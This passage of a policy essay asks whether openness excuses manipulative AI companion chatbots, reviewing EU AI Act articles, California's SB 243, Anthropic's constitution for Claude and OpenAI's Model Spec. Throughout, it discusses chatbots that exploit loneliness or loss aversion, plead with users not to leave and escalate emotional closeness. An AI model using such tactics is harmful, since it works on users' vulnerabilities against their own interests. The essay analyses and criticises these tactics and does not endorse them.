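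The candid companion app would probably escape the ban in most cases, mainly because losing half an hour's sleep is not a significant harm and a user who has logged off on nine nights out of ten can evidently resist. Those reasons would matter more than the app's candour. The answer could be different for someone who stays up until three every night and loses her job, because the recital covers serious effects on health and finances, as well as harms that accumulate over time. She might also be able to show that she had tried to stop and couldn't, which the phrase about resistance seems to require.

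Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It makes no exception for people who know what is happening. A child may understand that an app is designed to keep her using it and still find it much harder than an adult would to stop. The article does not list loneliness, although it is probably the vulnerability most relevant to companion apps.

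Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out companies' duties to inform people. Providers of chatbots must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article does not require a chatbot to disclose whose interests it serves or what methods it uses. In experiments, AI labels have done little to reduce persuasion. Another recital adds that complying with these duties does not mean that the use of a system is lawful, so an operator can't answer a charge of manipulation by pointing to its AI label.

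The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 requires political adverts to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. People targeted using their personal data must also be told the main logic behind the targeting. The regulation does not apply to chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a template for requiring persuasive chatbots to disclose their purpose. They add that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a company could lie about what its chatbot is for.

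### California and the AI companies

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express thoughts of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

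An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. An operator can therefore comply with the law and still have its chatbot beg an adult not to leave, with or without an explanation. The law does not prohibit manipulation, so the question of whether openness is a defence does not arise. The break reminder comes closest to helping someone resist, but operators do not have to show it to adults.

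Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses disclosure as a test, in which Claude considers whether it would be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them and whether that person would be upset to find out. Claude can apply this test without disclosing anything, just as a salesman can ask himself whether he would mind if a customer heard how he talks about her in the back office, and change his pitch if he would.

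A shameless influencer passes any such test. The companion app, for example, openly shares its tactic every night. Asking whether the user would be upset is better, because the answer depends on her reaction, but people can get used to such tactics. The constitution also tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. "I'll miss you" breaks these rules if it is false or works by exploiting loneliness, even if the app discloses the tactic. Companies that build products on Claude can't override the constitution's ban on manipulating users against their interests.

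The constitution is less clear about the runner who wants an assistant to use her loss aversion. Read strictly, the rule about psychological weaknesses would forbid it. But "If you skip tonight, you lose a 23-day streak" is accurate, and it is relevant because she decided that the streak should matter. An assistant that stuck to true remarks like this could probably do what she asked without breaking the rule. It would have to refuse if she asked it to invent a rival who was training harder.

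OpenAI treats openness and respect for people's choices as separate obligations. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The companion app's announcement does fairly well on honesty and transparency, but "I'll miss you" does nothing for human agency, and on this scheme honesty can't make up for that. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully live up to the document.

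OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contains a few red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged from the previous version. One is that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. There is no exception for manipulation that people know about, and no definition of manipulation, so someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence could read the exception into the word itself.

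The 2025 version was more detailed. The model was never to steer users toward its own agenda or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. One example of a bad reply included the line "you mean the world to me". But if a user wrote, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the model was supposed to try, because OpenAI permitted most persuasion that a user had requested. Whether the model was right to try to change someone's mind could therefore depend on whether the user had asked it to, even if it was equally open in both cases.

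That version's rule against steering users applied to the model's own agenda, which left a gap for agendas set by operators. A developer could instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI accepted that users might not know about the instruction, though it prohibited some forms of intentional deception. When a companion app tries to keep someone from going to bed, the agenda is usually the operator's.
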